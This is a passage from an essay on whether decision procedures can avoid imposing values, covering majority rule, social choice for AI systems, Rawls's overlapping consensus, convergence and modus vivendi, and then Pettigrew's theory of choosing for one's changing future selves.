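Not imposing values could also mean using a procedure that treats everybody alike. But more than one procedure does that, and they can favour different people. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, notes that a coin toss between two options is as fair to each person as a vote. So is a lottery that draws one resident's name and adopts that resident's choice. Yet hardly anyone thinks a town should make its laws by chance, so Estlund concludes that fairness alone cannot explain why people prefer majority rule.

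Waldron's answer was that majority rule gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the result. Suppose 101 residents vote on two options, and each is equally likely to choose either. A resident's vote decides the result if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. In the lottery, each resident has about a 1 per cent chance of deciding the result.

Estlund replies that Waldron still has to explain why this chance matters, and that valuing it would favour very small assemblies, where each vote is more likely to be decisive. The calculation also assumes that the town is evenly divided. If each neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of voting against Ruth, the chance that her vote decides the result falls below one in a billion. Her chance of being drawn in the lottery is still 1 per cent, and she also gets her way whenever the draw picks someone who agrees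 with her. Permanent minorities therefore do better under a lottery, while people who are often in the majority do better under majority rule. Both procedures treat everyone alike, so the town needs some further value to choose between them.

### What designers have to decide in advance

Others argue that every procedure imposes some values, because somebody must first decide who counts, what the options are and how to combine people's views. Baum (2020) makes this case in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* about AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. One attraction of such systems is that programmers would not impose their own ethics on everybody else. Baum replies that society has no single combined view for the AI to find, because the result depends on three choices, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

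*Standing* is about whose views count. Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to travel from the people who ride in it. They gain from a quicker journey, while everyone else breathes the pollution and has no say. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the car. Designers must also decide whether to count the views of children, future generations and animals. When Baum wrote, about a quarter of the world's people were under 15.

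*Measurement* is about how to find out what those people value. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will learn to speed, but one that learns from her answers about how people should drive will learn to save energy. Either could reasonably count as her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The estimated discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent a year, which makes future gains more important than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worthless. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in method.

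*Aggregation* means combining the views. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method for rankings, and Baum adds the problem of values that people refuse to trade off. For example, one person might think nobody may ever pollute heavily, while another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. The system cannot compare these views if it gives both infinite strength, but capping their strength misrepresents what both people believe.

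Somebody also has to draw up the list of options. The town is choosing between a chapel, a shelter and a hall because people proposed those, and nobody proposed selling the building. Similarly, people who train an AI model by picking the better of two responses can't pick a third that the model never wrote.

Baum says that even a very capable AI could not work out these questions for itself, because the way it considers them depends on how its designers set it up. He compares the problem to deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

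Other writers find value judgments in choices that look technical. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers systems that learn ethics from examples of human behaviour, and asks whose behaviour they should learn from and who should decide. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that representing someone's values as a utility function is itself a moral commitment, since it assumes the values fit on one scale. Giving a system several separate objectives postpones the problem, because the system still needs some way to choose between them when it has to act. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that AI developers often combine people's values implicitly, so they may make these choices without noticing.

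Seth Baum concludes that the case for social choice is weaker than it looks, and that the case for building in a chosen ethical view is correspondingly stronger. The first claim seems right, but the second needs more support, because having to make some value judgments doesn't give designers a reason to make all of them. A town clerk who lets only residents over 16 vote on a chapel imposes a value judgment on the 15-year-olds, but she would impose much more on everyone if she chose the chapel herself.

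### Overlapping consensus

Political philosophers have long known that procedures depend on values, and several have tried to find values that people with different outlooks could all accept. Rawls proposed an overlapping consensus. As quoted in *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011), it consists of the reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that are likely to last for generations and attract many followers in a roughly just society. Their followers share a *political conception of justice*, which covers a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its citizens' rights. Under this conception, everyone could vote on the schoolhouse and nobody would have to worship in it, but the town would still have to decide its use.

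Rawls's citizens can keep their own deepest reasons, but they must still agree on a good deal, including the political conception itself and its idea that citizens are free and equal. Rawls explained this idea using two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice. The other is the capacity to form, revise, and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living.

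The ability to revise one's values is therefore fundamental to Rawls's theory. He asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, race, sex or values. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be Ruth or Ines has a reason to protect both women's interests, including their interest in being able to change their minds. On this view, Tom's basic rights don't depend on his current values, so if he joins Ruth's church at 34 and leaves it at 50, he keeps the same rights throughout.

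This is not neutral between all values. Some people think that the best life is one of unquestioning faith and that leaving the faith is a terrible wrong. Rawls replied that the capacity to revise one's values belongs to a view of people as citizens, and is not an ideal for the whole of life. Ruth can believe that it would be a disaster for Tom to leave the church, as long as she agrees that the law should let him. But even that agreement would be a lot to ask in some religious communities.

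Rawls valued this kind of consensus mainly because he expected it to last. He argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that institutions which rest only on the interests of individuals or groups depend on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". If people support an arrangement for moral reasons, they have less cause to abandon it when they become powerful enough to demand better terms. Later, in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), he replied to critics who suspected that seeking such a consensus made philosophy "political" in the wrong way, by tailoring justice to whatever existing groups would accept. He answered that philosophers should work out the political conception first, and only then ask whether people with different outlooks could support it.

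Changes in people's values don't weaken the consensus as long as people move from one doctrine that supports it to another. Tom can go from a secular outlook to a Christian one and find reasons for religious freedom in both. The consensus weakens if many people move to outlooks that don't support it. It can also weaken when nobody changes outlook, if Waldron is right that a Christian and a secular liberal understand toleration differently and that new disputes will expose this.

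Gabriel applies Rawls's idea to AI. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, even if one moral theory is true. Human rights are his leading candidate, because people support them for different reasons in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, mostly limit what an AI system may do. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them. He also discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Some of the apparent consensus may therefore be only verbal.

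### Convergence

The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier developed an alternative, usually called the *convergence* view. They agree with Rawls's followers that a law is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to accept it, but disagree about what kinds of reasons count. Rawls let people support the basic framework for their own religious or philosophical reasons, but he thought they should be able to justify important laws to each other in shared terms. The convergence view requires only that a reason be intelligible, which means that other people can see why it is a good one by the standards of the person who holds it.

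Suppose someone proposes a ban on amplified sound in the town square before noon on Sundays. Ruth supports it because her congregation is at prayer, Daniel because people who slept badly outdoors can rest there, and Ines because she teaches the piano nearby. The rule passes the test without any of them needing to find the others' reasons convincing.

Private reasons can also defeat a proposal. Gaus compared each possible rule with having no rule on the subject, and rejected it if a reasonable person would rather have no rule. Ruth might want to ban all Sunday trading, for instance, but Daniel would rather have no rule, because casual workers would lose a day's pay. Several rules may pass this test, even though people rank them differently. Gaus thought a group could settle on one of them as a convention develops over time.

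Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, considers it a benefit that private reasons can enter this way. He thinks it shifts attention from ideal deliberation to the design of institutions. People may not have to explain their deepest convictions at a public meeting if institutions respond to those convictions in other ways.

Convergence requires fewer shared reasons than overlapping consensus does, but people must still accept that laws have to be justified to each person and that having no rule is the right fallback. The fallback matters for the same reason as the zero point in the Nash product. If "no rule" means an empty schoolhouse, Ruth may again have a veto over the hall. The test therefore tends to favor people who are content with things as they are. Somebody also has to decide who counts as reasonable, and whether to consult people's actual views or the views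 they would hold after more thought.

Because each rule needs everybody's support, one person's change of mind can undo it. If Ines gave up teaching and came to prefer having no rule to having quiet Sunday mornings, the ban would lose its justification even though Ruth and Daniel felt as strongly as before. The other rules would still be justified, because each has its own support and does not depend on a shared conception of justice. How often rules would lose their justification this way depends on how many of them people only slightly prefer to having no rule.

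### Modus vivendi

A *modus vivendi* is a settlement that people accept because they prefer it to continued conflict. Suppose Daniel's supporters have been blocking the permit for a new church on the edge of town, and they agree to stop if Ruth's supporters drop their campaign for the schoolhouse. Both groups can accept this deal without thinking it is just, as long as they prefer it to the fight and trust each other to keep to it.

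This requires less agreement than overlapping consensus or convergence, and people who reject the idea of equal citizenship can take part. Some AI researchers similarly propose training systems to behave appropriately in each setting without assuming that the people there share values.

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi was too unstable to be a good foundation for society. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Members of each faith believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so tolerance lasted only while neither side could win. In the town, Ruth's congregation might similarly double in size and decide that it can now have both the new church and the schoolhouse.

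One person's change of values makes almost no difference to a modus vivendi, because the deal never depended on that person's reasons for accepting it. But if several hundred people change theirs, the balance of power shifts and the stronger side may reopen the deal.

Rawls suggested that people could first accept toleration as a truce and then come to value it as they saw that it worked. This change in their values would make the arrangement stable. He offered this only as a plausible path, and people may not take it.

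### A member who rejects equal counting

Joseph belongs to Ruth's congregation. He believes that God gave the church elders the right to govern, and that the votes of unbelievers should not count. He isn't an elder, so he has nothing personal to gain, and he has held this view sincerely for decades.

Rawls would exclude Joseph from the overlapping consensus. Rawls counted people as reasonable only if they were willing to live with others on fair terms as free and equal citizens. Joseph would keep his vote and his freedom of worship, but the rest of the town would not need him to agree to equal voting.

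On the convergence view, whether Joseph can veto equal voting depends on what he thinks of the alternatives. If he prefers it to having no way of making decisions, perhaps because he thinks God hates disorder, he has his own reason to accept it as second best. But if he would rather have no procedure, he can veto equal voting unless Gaus and Vallier exclude him as unreasonable, which is Rawls's solution.

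A modus vivendi can include Joseph without anyone judging his beliefs, but its terms would depend on how strong his side is. If most of the town agreed with him, the settlement might give each elder ten votes, and Daniel would have to put up with that. The town could accommodate Joseph only by giving up treating Daniel as an equal.

Estlund argues that no theory of legitimacy can give weight to every objection. His extreme example is a citizen who rejects any proposal that would not make him king. Excluding this citizen is easy, but Joseph is harder, because he is neither selfish nor irrational. Estlund thinks that Waldron faces the same difficulty, since he seems to hold three views that cannot all be true:

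- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody can reasonably reject.
- People can reasonably reject any view about fairness, justice or legitimacy.
- A fair process of discussion and majority voting makes decisions legitimate.

The first two together imply that no political power is legitimate, which contradicts the third. Waldron suggests in reply that people who reasonably reject majority rule may have no duty to obey its results, but that the state may still enforce them. Estlund answers that if the state may coerce people without a justification they can accept, it could have skipped the vote and enforced the best laws. He concludes that some objections must count as unreasonable even though they are neither crazy nor vicious.

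A town that counts everyone equally seems to impose equality on Joseph, and it should admit this. It can still defend doing so on the grounds that his alternative would impose far more on everyone else.

### Disagreement about procedures

Joseph is an unusual case, but ordinary democrats also disagree about procedures, including the voting age, electoral systems and the powers of courts. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron considers the suggestion that a society should choose whichever procedure produces the best results. People who disagree about what is just can't use this test together, because a libertarian will want a constitution that protects free markets and a social democrat will want one that makes redistribution easier. They can't choose the fairest procedure either, because they also disagree about fairness, a problem Waldron calls "disagreement all the way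 down".

This threatens an infinite regress, because the town needs a procedure to settle the schoolhouse question, another procedure to choose that one, and so on. The philosopher Thomas Christiano raised this as an objection to Waldron. If people must take a stand on something despite disagreement, why not take a stand on the schoolhouse directly?

Waldron answers that the town needs some procedure anyway, so it has to consider the reasons for and against different ones. Disagreement also raises its own questions, such as who should have a voice, which people can't answer by repeating what they think of the chapel. He adds that Christiano has not shown the regress to be vicious.

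In practice, people stop the regress by using whatever procedure they already have. Waldron doesn't think this begs the question. If a society uses majority voting (procedure A) to decide whether to keep majority voting, that "is not to privilege procedure A; it is simply to use it". He accepts that the result may lack legitimacy. If only men can vote, they have no right to decide for everyone whether women may vote. But it doesn't follow that a king or a court has that right, so Waldron says the society is in a "legitimacy-free zone", where people can only hope that a legitimate system emerges.

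Even so, using a procedure can determine the result. Suppose that 60 of the town's 100 voters want decisions by simple majority, and 40 want to require two-thirds. If the town currently uses simple majorities, it will keep them, by 60 votes to 40. If it requires two-thirds, it will keep that rule, because 60 votes are too few to change it. The same voters with the same views end up with different rules, depending on which rule they started with. Waldron can say that nobody intended to favour the existing rule, but either the 40 or the 60 will still have to live under a rule they oppose.

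Waldron's argument also challenges all three replies to the problem of imposed values. Rawls thought that reasonable people would always disagree about how to live, but he hoped for more agreement about justice. Waldron sees no reason to expect it, since abortion, free speech and economic redistribution are questions of justice and people disagree about them in good faith. An overlapping consensus might therefore cover only very abstract principles, and leave the town to argue about what they mean.

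Supporters of convergence must account for disagreement about whether a law has passed their test. Billingham's *Convergence Liberalism and the Problem of Disagreement Concerning Public Justification* addresses a dilemma posed by Steven Wall. If a law also needs everyone to agree that it has passed, hardly any law will be legitimate. If it doesn't, the state will enforce laws on people who sincerely believe the laws are unjustified, which the theory seems meant to prevent. Billingham defends enforcement in such cases. That keeps the theory workable, but only by treating one view of justification as correct despite reasonable disagreement about it.

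A modus vivendi avoids the regress because the parties don't claim that their procedure is legitimate. They stop when they reach terms that nobody is willing to fight over. This is close to Waldron's idea of using whatever procedure is available, although he wanted people to see the results as binding, and a truce gives them no reason to.

Waldron held that politics arises when people disagree but still feel a need to act together. In *The Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi worries that a one-sided focus on disagreement obscures the more basic shared political life, and argues that this is a fragile achievement that needs continual support. If so, the regress stops where people care enough about deciding together to accept a procedure they would not have chosen. They have to share this attitude, even if they share no theory of why the procedure is right.

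### Which impositions are avoidable

A decision procedure can avoid some impositions. The town doesn't have to make anyone profess a value, or officially declare that music matters more than worship. It also doesn't have to decide things that people can decide separately. As Waldron notes, no society needs a common position on the meaning of *Hamlet*. The town has only one schoolhouse, but an AI system that answers millions of people one at a time often doesn't need to give them all the same answer. Designers can also always say openly whom they counted and how, so that people who disagree can at least object to specific choices.

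Other impositions can be reduced but not removed. The town could let any resident add an option to the list, although somebody has to close it eventually. Developers could measure people's values in several ways and look more closely wherever the answers differ. The town could promise its next building to the losers. It could also choose a conversion that is cheap to reverse, which would help Tom, though a community may owe members who change their minds more than a second vote. Waldron objects to putting a disputed question beyond the reach of any vote, but not to rules that slow down changes to important decisions.

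A decision procedure cannot avoid imposing a few values. Somebody must decide who counts in the first round, how to combine their views and what happens if they fail to agree. Refusing to decide doesn't help, because it leaves the existing arrangement in place. Any procedure that people can rely on will also sometimes bind a person who sincerely rejects it.

These last impositions are not all equally bad. Comparing elected legislatures with courts, Waldron says that citizens whose legislature makes a mistake can at least take comfort that the mistake was their own. Under equal voting, Joseph can argue for rule by the elders, vote for it and try again next year, while Daniel could do none of this if the elders ruled. That is a good reason to prefer equal voting, but it appeals to the value of having a say, which Joseph may not share.

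## Choosing for one person whose values change

Under equal voting, Joseph can try again next year. But Tom at 34 has no vote in what the town decides when he is 24, and a different voting rule wouldn't give him one. Even if Tom owned the schoolhouse, he would still have to choose between what he values now and what he may value later.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats this as a problem about rational choice. His main example is Aneri, who must choose between job offers as a trainee police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her well. Police work would frustrate her with her present values because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people often take on the values of those they work with. If Aneri joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity much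 more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

Changes like this seem to be common. The 2021 Open for Debate blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves*, based on the book, cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem about past desires. As a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. After he lost the desire, he asked whether having once had it still gave him any reason to write poems.

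According to the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This works well for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but Aneri can't apply it until she knows whether to use her present values, the values she would have as a police officer, or some mixture of the two.

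### Present values only

The simplest answer is that Aneri should use the values she has when she decides, which favour the conservation job. Pettigrew objects that this rule would let people abandon their current values only when doing so happened to serve those values. Someone who cares little for children could never have a good reason to become a parent, however sure they were that they would come to love it.

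Relying on present values can also be self-defeating. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media and would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour, but who knows that once they log on they will want to stay. If they act on their current preference each time, they log on and stay, which is the result they like least both beforehand and afterwards. They can avoid this by predicting their own behaviour and not logging on, or by installing an app that cuts them off after five minutes.

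A person who always acts on their current values can fail to finish anything if those values change often enough. A review of the philosopher Brian Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* describes an imaginary student called Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. She never completes a degree, although she may be following her current desires perfectly at every moment.

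Defenders of present values can reply that those values include concern for one's later self. Aneri may care now whether she will be happy at 40. Pettigrew accepts that people have such concerns, but he distinguishes what Aneri values at a given time from the overall values she should use to make decisions. Even if her present values include concern for her later ones, she still needs to know how much concern is appropriate, so this reply leaves the original question unanswered.

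### Deeper preferences that never change

Perhaps Aneri's basic values stay the same and only the means of satisfying them change. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a friend offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew prefers lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate later, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating all week, but the flavour that gives him that pleasure changes. His brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke works because the brother really cares about enjoying his food.

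It is harder to say what Aneri values throughout her life. The best candidate may be getting whatever she endorses at the time. Her choice would then depend on how well her life at each moment satisfies the values she holds then.

Pettigrew thinks this approach gives too much weight to whether people have what they want at each moment. Chinara badly wants to have written a novel but has no interest in writing one, and she expects to stop caring about it as soon as she has finished. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, yet it seems rational for her to write the book. The approach also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri would have to join the police even if the job suited her later self only slightly better, however completely it changed her. It is hard to see what it would mean for her to value self-direction if she would give it up for such a small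 gain.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they value. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, he probably will. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested something close to letting such *higher-order preferences* settle the choice. On that approach, Giang should see more of Gail.

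This works for Giang because his higher-order preference is settled. But higher-order preferences often change together with the preferences they are about. Before joining the police, Aneri may be glad that she values self-direction, and afterwards she may be glad that she values conformity. She could then ask which of these attitudes she prefers, but that preference could change too, and so on without end.

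It is also unclear why higher-order preferences should override lower-order ones. Someone who loves reality television but wishes they loved Handel could try to change their taste, or they could decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it. Pettigrew compares this to finding that two of one's beliefs conflict, which shows that at least one has to change but not which one.

### A true self

One tempting view is that people have a true self, and only its preferences should count. On this view, when the person on social media wants another 25 minutes, this isn't what they really want.

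Pettigrew draws a similar distinction with two dying atheists. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has valued facing death without religious comfort, but as he is dying he becomes terrified and wants a priest. Brenda sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican, returns to it every day and finds God. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds his old values and fear is pulling him away from them, while Brenda's values have really changed.

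This helps to separate a change of values from a passing urge, but it doesn't show whether one lasting set of values is truer than another, which Aneri would need to know. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) doubts that people have a core self for later selves to betray. He argues that carers should be slow to dismiss what a person with dementia now wants merely because it differs from what they wanted before. Dementia can make people's beliefs about the effects of their choices less reliable, but he thinks this gives carers a reason to help with those beliefs, not to substitute other goals.

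### One correct set of values

Someone who rejects subjectivism can say that a change of values is a change of opinion about what is really valuable. New parents sometimes say, for example, that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. On this view, Aneri should act on her best current estimate of the correct values and treat her future opinion as evidence about them.

The strength of that evidence depends on why her opinion would change. Pettigrew describes someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and expects that in ten minutes they will believe they are floating in outer space. This gives them no reason to believe it now. If police culture would make Aneri more conformist without teaching her anything about conformity, she could ignore her future opinion for the same reason.

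Pettigrew's main objection is that this solution needs far more objective truth about value than most people believe in. Most people agree that the end of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But to settle Aneri's choice, there must also be a correct answer to exactly how much self-direction is worth a given amount of conformity. A more modest objectivism might rule out only cruel values, but that would probably leave Aneri's choice open.

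### Experiences that teach and change people

Aneri has a good idea of what police work would be like, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, people can't know this in advance. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, as when somebody who has lived in a black-and-white room first sees red. It is *personally transformative* if it changes who they are, including their core values. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

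According to Paul, people facing such an experience cannot know how much they would value it, so they cannot calculate its expected utility. She suggests they instead ask whether they value discovering what the new life is like. Pettigrew replies that this ignores everything else at stake, and that one could as easily decide whether to have a child by considering only the moral value of doing so, or only the aesthetic value.

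His alternative is to treat one's own future values as another uncertainty. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at minus 12. With no other information, a prospective parent could use these figures as probabilities and get an expected value of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6, or minus 0.8. If staying childless scores zero, it is slightly better than having a child on this calculation.

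Paul thinks that someone who chose this way would be alienated from the decision, because they would be deferring to statistics about other people. Pettigrew answers that they would be using those statistics as evidence about themselves. This seems right, but the quality of the evidence depends on the comparison group. The philosopher Sarah Moss has argued that such statistics don't give people knowledge of what their own values will be, because a person may belong to a smaller group whose experience differs. Pettigrew agrees that crude statistics are not enough, but thinks requiring knowledge would rule out most decisions, including whether to carry an umbrella.

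In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire a new value by working towards it over years while grasping it only partly, rather than by making one big choice. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to love music as other people do, although she can't yet say what is good about it. Her reason for going is provisional, and she expects to understand it better later. A student who only wanted an easy grade would not be aspiring in Callard's sense.

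Callard's account fits Giang and many prospective parents. On this account, they have a reason to change that their existing values don't fully explain. But Aneri only predicts that she will come to value conformity, and doesn't aspire to it. Aspirants can also be wrong about whether the value they are working towards is worth having. Feeling satisfied afterwards is weak evidence that they were right, since Aneri would feel satisfied after changing too.

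### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, instead of looking for the one right set of values. He compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among the department's members. Whoever holds it may give some extra weight to their own projects, but must also consider everybody else's.

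The method has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes, including how one's values would develop in each.
2. Score each outcome from the point of view of every self that would exist in it, using a common scale.
3. Take a weighted average of those scores, with weights that add up to one.
4. Multiply each average by the present probability of that outcome, and add up the results for each option.

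For Aneri, suppose police work scores 2 by her present values and 9 by the values she would have as a police officer. Conservation work scores 8 by both, because that job wouldn't change her values. If we ignore past selves and give the later self weight *w*, the present self has weight 1 − *w*, and police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*. This is greater than 8 only if *w* is more than 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

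| Weight on later self | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 6/7 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 |

The top row represents the view that only present values count. The bottom row gives the same answer as the view that Aneri should get as much as possible of whatever she will want at the time. In the rows between them, her present values count against a change but don't rule it out.

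The result depends heavily on the scores. Pettigrew's own figures give police work 3 now and 10 later, and conservation work 5 throughout. Police work wins whenever the later self has a weight above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

The choice also depends on how likely Aneri is to change. Suppose, with the first set of scores, that police work has only an 80 per cent chance of changing her values and would otherwise still score 2. Even if she gave all the weight to her later self, police work would have an expected score of 7.6, which is less than 8.

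Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs. All of Aneri's selves want their beliefs to be true, so her present self can treat the others' beliefs as evidence and then rely on her own updated beliefs. If subjectivism is true, values have no such shared aim, so a later self could fairly complain if Aneri took note of that self's values and then ignored them.

He averages scores because combining rankings would make Arrow's theorem apply again and lose information about how much each self cares. Rankings would be less open to manipulation here, though, because selves don't submit ballots and so can't misreport their preferences as Ines did under the Borda count. The nearest equivalent would be for someone who wanted to be a police officer to train himself to dislike books, so that a rival career as a librarian fell to the bottom of his ranking.

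### Whether past values count

The method can also give weight to values that a person has abandoned. Many philosophers think this would be a mistake. The utilitarian Richard Brandt thought it strange for anybody to decide what to do partly based on what they wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew thinks past values sometimes matter. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Then she lost interest in music and became passionate about particle physics. Two weeks later, she received a university offer to study physics and an invitation to join a band. Her earlier selves did the work that earned her the university place, but they did it for the sake of music.

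Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, it seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Pettigrew thinks Blandine may likewise give some weight to the wishes of the past selves who made sacrifices for her.

The two cases differ because Blandine changed her mind, whereas Roshni's grandmother kept her hopes until she died. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves never changed their minds, because they ceased to exist before the change. This reply is only as convincing as the claim that her past and present selves are separate. People who think of Blandine as one person will say that she has released herself from her old ambition, as someone can release a friend from a promise.

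Even if the comparison works, it supports only a limited conclusion. Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet would matter more if he had given something up for it and his older self had benefited. Pettigrew applies the same idea to living wills. If someone with dementia wants to leave their estate to a new cause, their earlier selves have some claim because they built up the estate. It is less clear that a lifelong vegetarian's past restraint obliges them to refuse meat once they have dementia.

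### Scoring different selves on one scale

Taking a weighted average across one person's present and later selves requires comparing their values on a common scale, just as averaging across different people does. Without this comparison, nobody can say that the later Aneri's 9 is higher than the present Aneri's 8.

Aneri's problem is harder than the town's in one way, because her selves' scores need a common zero as well as common units. When the same people exist whatever a group chooses, adding 6 to all of one person's scores raises every option equally, so the ranking doesn't change. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police. With equal weights, adding 6 to all of that self's scores raises police work from 5.5 to 8.5, above conservation work, which stays at 8.

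One proposal is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this because people could then raise the score of a lemon ice cream by imagining worse disasters. He instead relies on people's ability to compare how they feel now with how they used to feel. As a police officer, Aneri might judge that she values police work more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as the gap she used to see between police work and a job she preferred. Two suitable judgments of this kind would fix both the units and the zero.

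Memory makes such judgments easier within one life than between Ruth and Daniel. But Aneri has to choose before she has the later values, so she can only guess what she would say. If Paul is right about parenthood, a prospective parent may not even be able to guess well.

### Selves that one option creates

Aneri's police self will exist only if she joins the police, which also raises a question about fairness. If she joins, she creates somebody who approves of the decision, and if she doesn't, nobody is left to regret it. It is as if one proposal for the schoolhouse would bring its own supporters to live in the town.

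In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a person who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He argues that people judging a possible life should ignore the opinion they would have of it if they lived differently. This seems sensible, since the contented conservation officer has no reason to care what she would have thought of her job had she become a police officer. But each option is then judged by the preferences the person would have after choosing it, and Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that this may leave no stable standard for what is good for someone.

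Counting a later self's approval can also lead to disturbing results. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and prefer having had them to having had any other. Few people would consider this a good reason to conceive now. She would presumably love the other child just as much, so being glad afterwards doesn't favour either choice.

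Some changes also look like corruption. Strohmaier (2021) mentions, in a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, people who once studied philosophy for the love of wisdom and now publish it to get tenure. A student who foresaw this change in herself might want to give her careerist future self very little weight. If subjectivism is true, she can't justify that by saying the later values are objectively worse, but she can say they are worse by her current standards.

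### Who sets the weights

Aneri could justify either job by choosing a suitable weight. Pettigrew thinks rationality places very few limits on the weights, so he offers considerations instead of rules. The main one comes from Parfit, who thought people have more reason to care about selves who share their memories, beliefs and other parts of their mental life. Pettigrew adds shared values. Giving more weight to similar selves protects people from feeling alienated from their own decisions.

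For Aneri, this favours the conservation job. Police work appeals only to a self with quite different values, and that difference is a reason to give that self less weight. Giving it a weight above 6/7 would be hard to defend on these grounds.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory gives limited practical help. She discusses Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should follow his present values, but Burri points out that the formal part of the theory doesn't imply this, because it lets Fernando choose any weights that add up to one.

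Burri then reverses the case. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. If similarity to her present self is what matters, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory can allow this too, and part of Burri's complaint is that it can accommodate almost any verdict. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

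Another difficulty is that the present self has to choose the weights. If Aneri sets *w* according to how much she now cares about her future, her present values still determine the decision. Averaging may improve her decision by making her consider her later self explicitly, but that later self cannot challenge the weight it receives.

### Instability and exploitation

The answer can also depend on how finely a person describes the options. Pettigrew adapts an objection from Matthias Hild and illustrates it with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Staying at home scores 0 for both friends.

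| | Biography | Drama | Chance it is a biography | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 3 | −5 | 75% | 1 |
| Noni | −5 | 3 | 25% | 1 |

Both expect to enjoy the film, so averaging their expected scores gives 1 and they should go. But if they first average their scores for each kind of film, biographies and dramas both get minus 1, so they should stay at home whatever they believe about the film.

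The level of detail in a description can also change how options score for one person. In an example from Pettigrew, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the description leaves out Sophie's personality, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If it distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0, because the parent's beliefs and values would change together as Sophie grew up.

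He responds that people should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of their possible selves cares about, so that adding more detail would make no difference. This solves the problem in theory, but a prospective parent can hardly list everything they might come to care about.

In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Arif Ahmed (2018) raises a different worry about giving less weight to distant selves. Parfit's idea is that people may care less about their distant future because they are less closely connected to it. Ahmed argues that the standard version of this idea supports only a kind of discounting that others could exploit.

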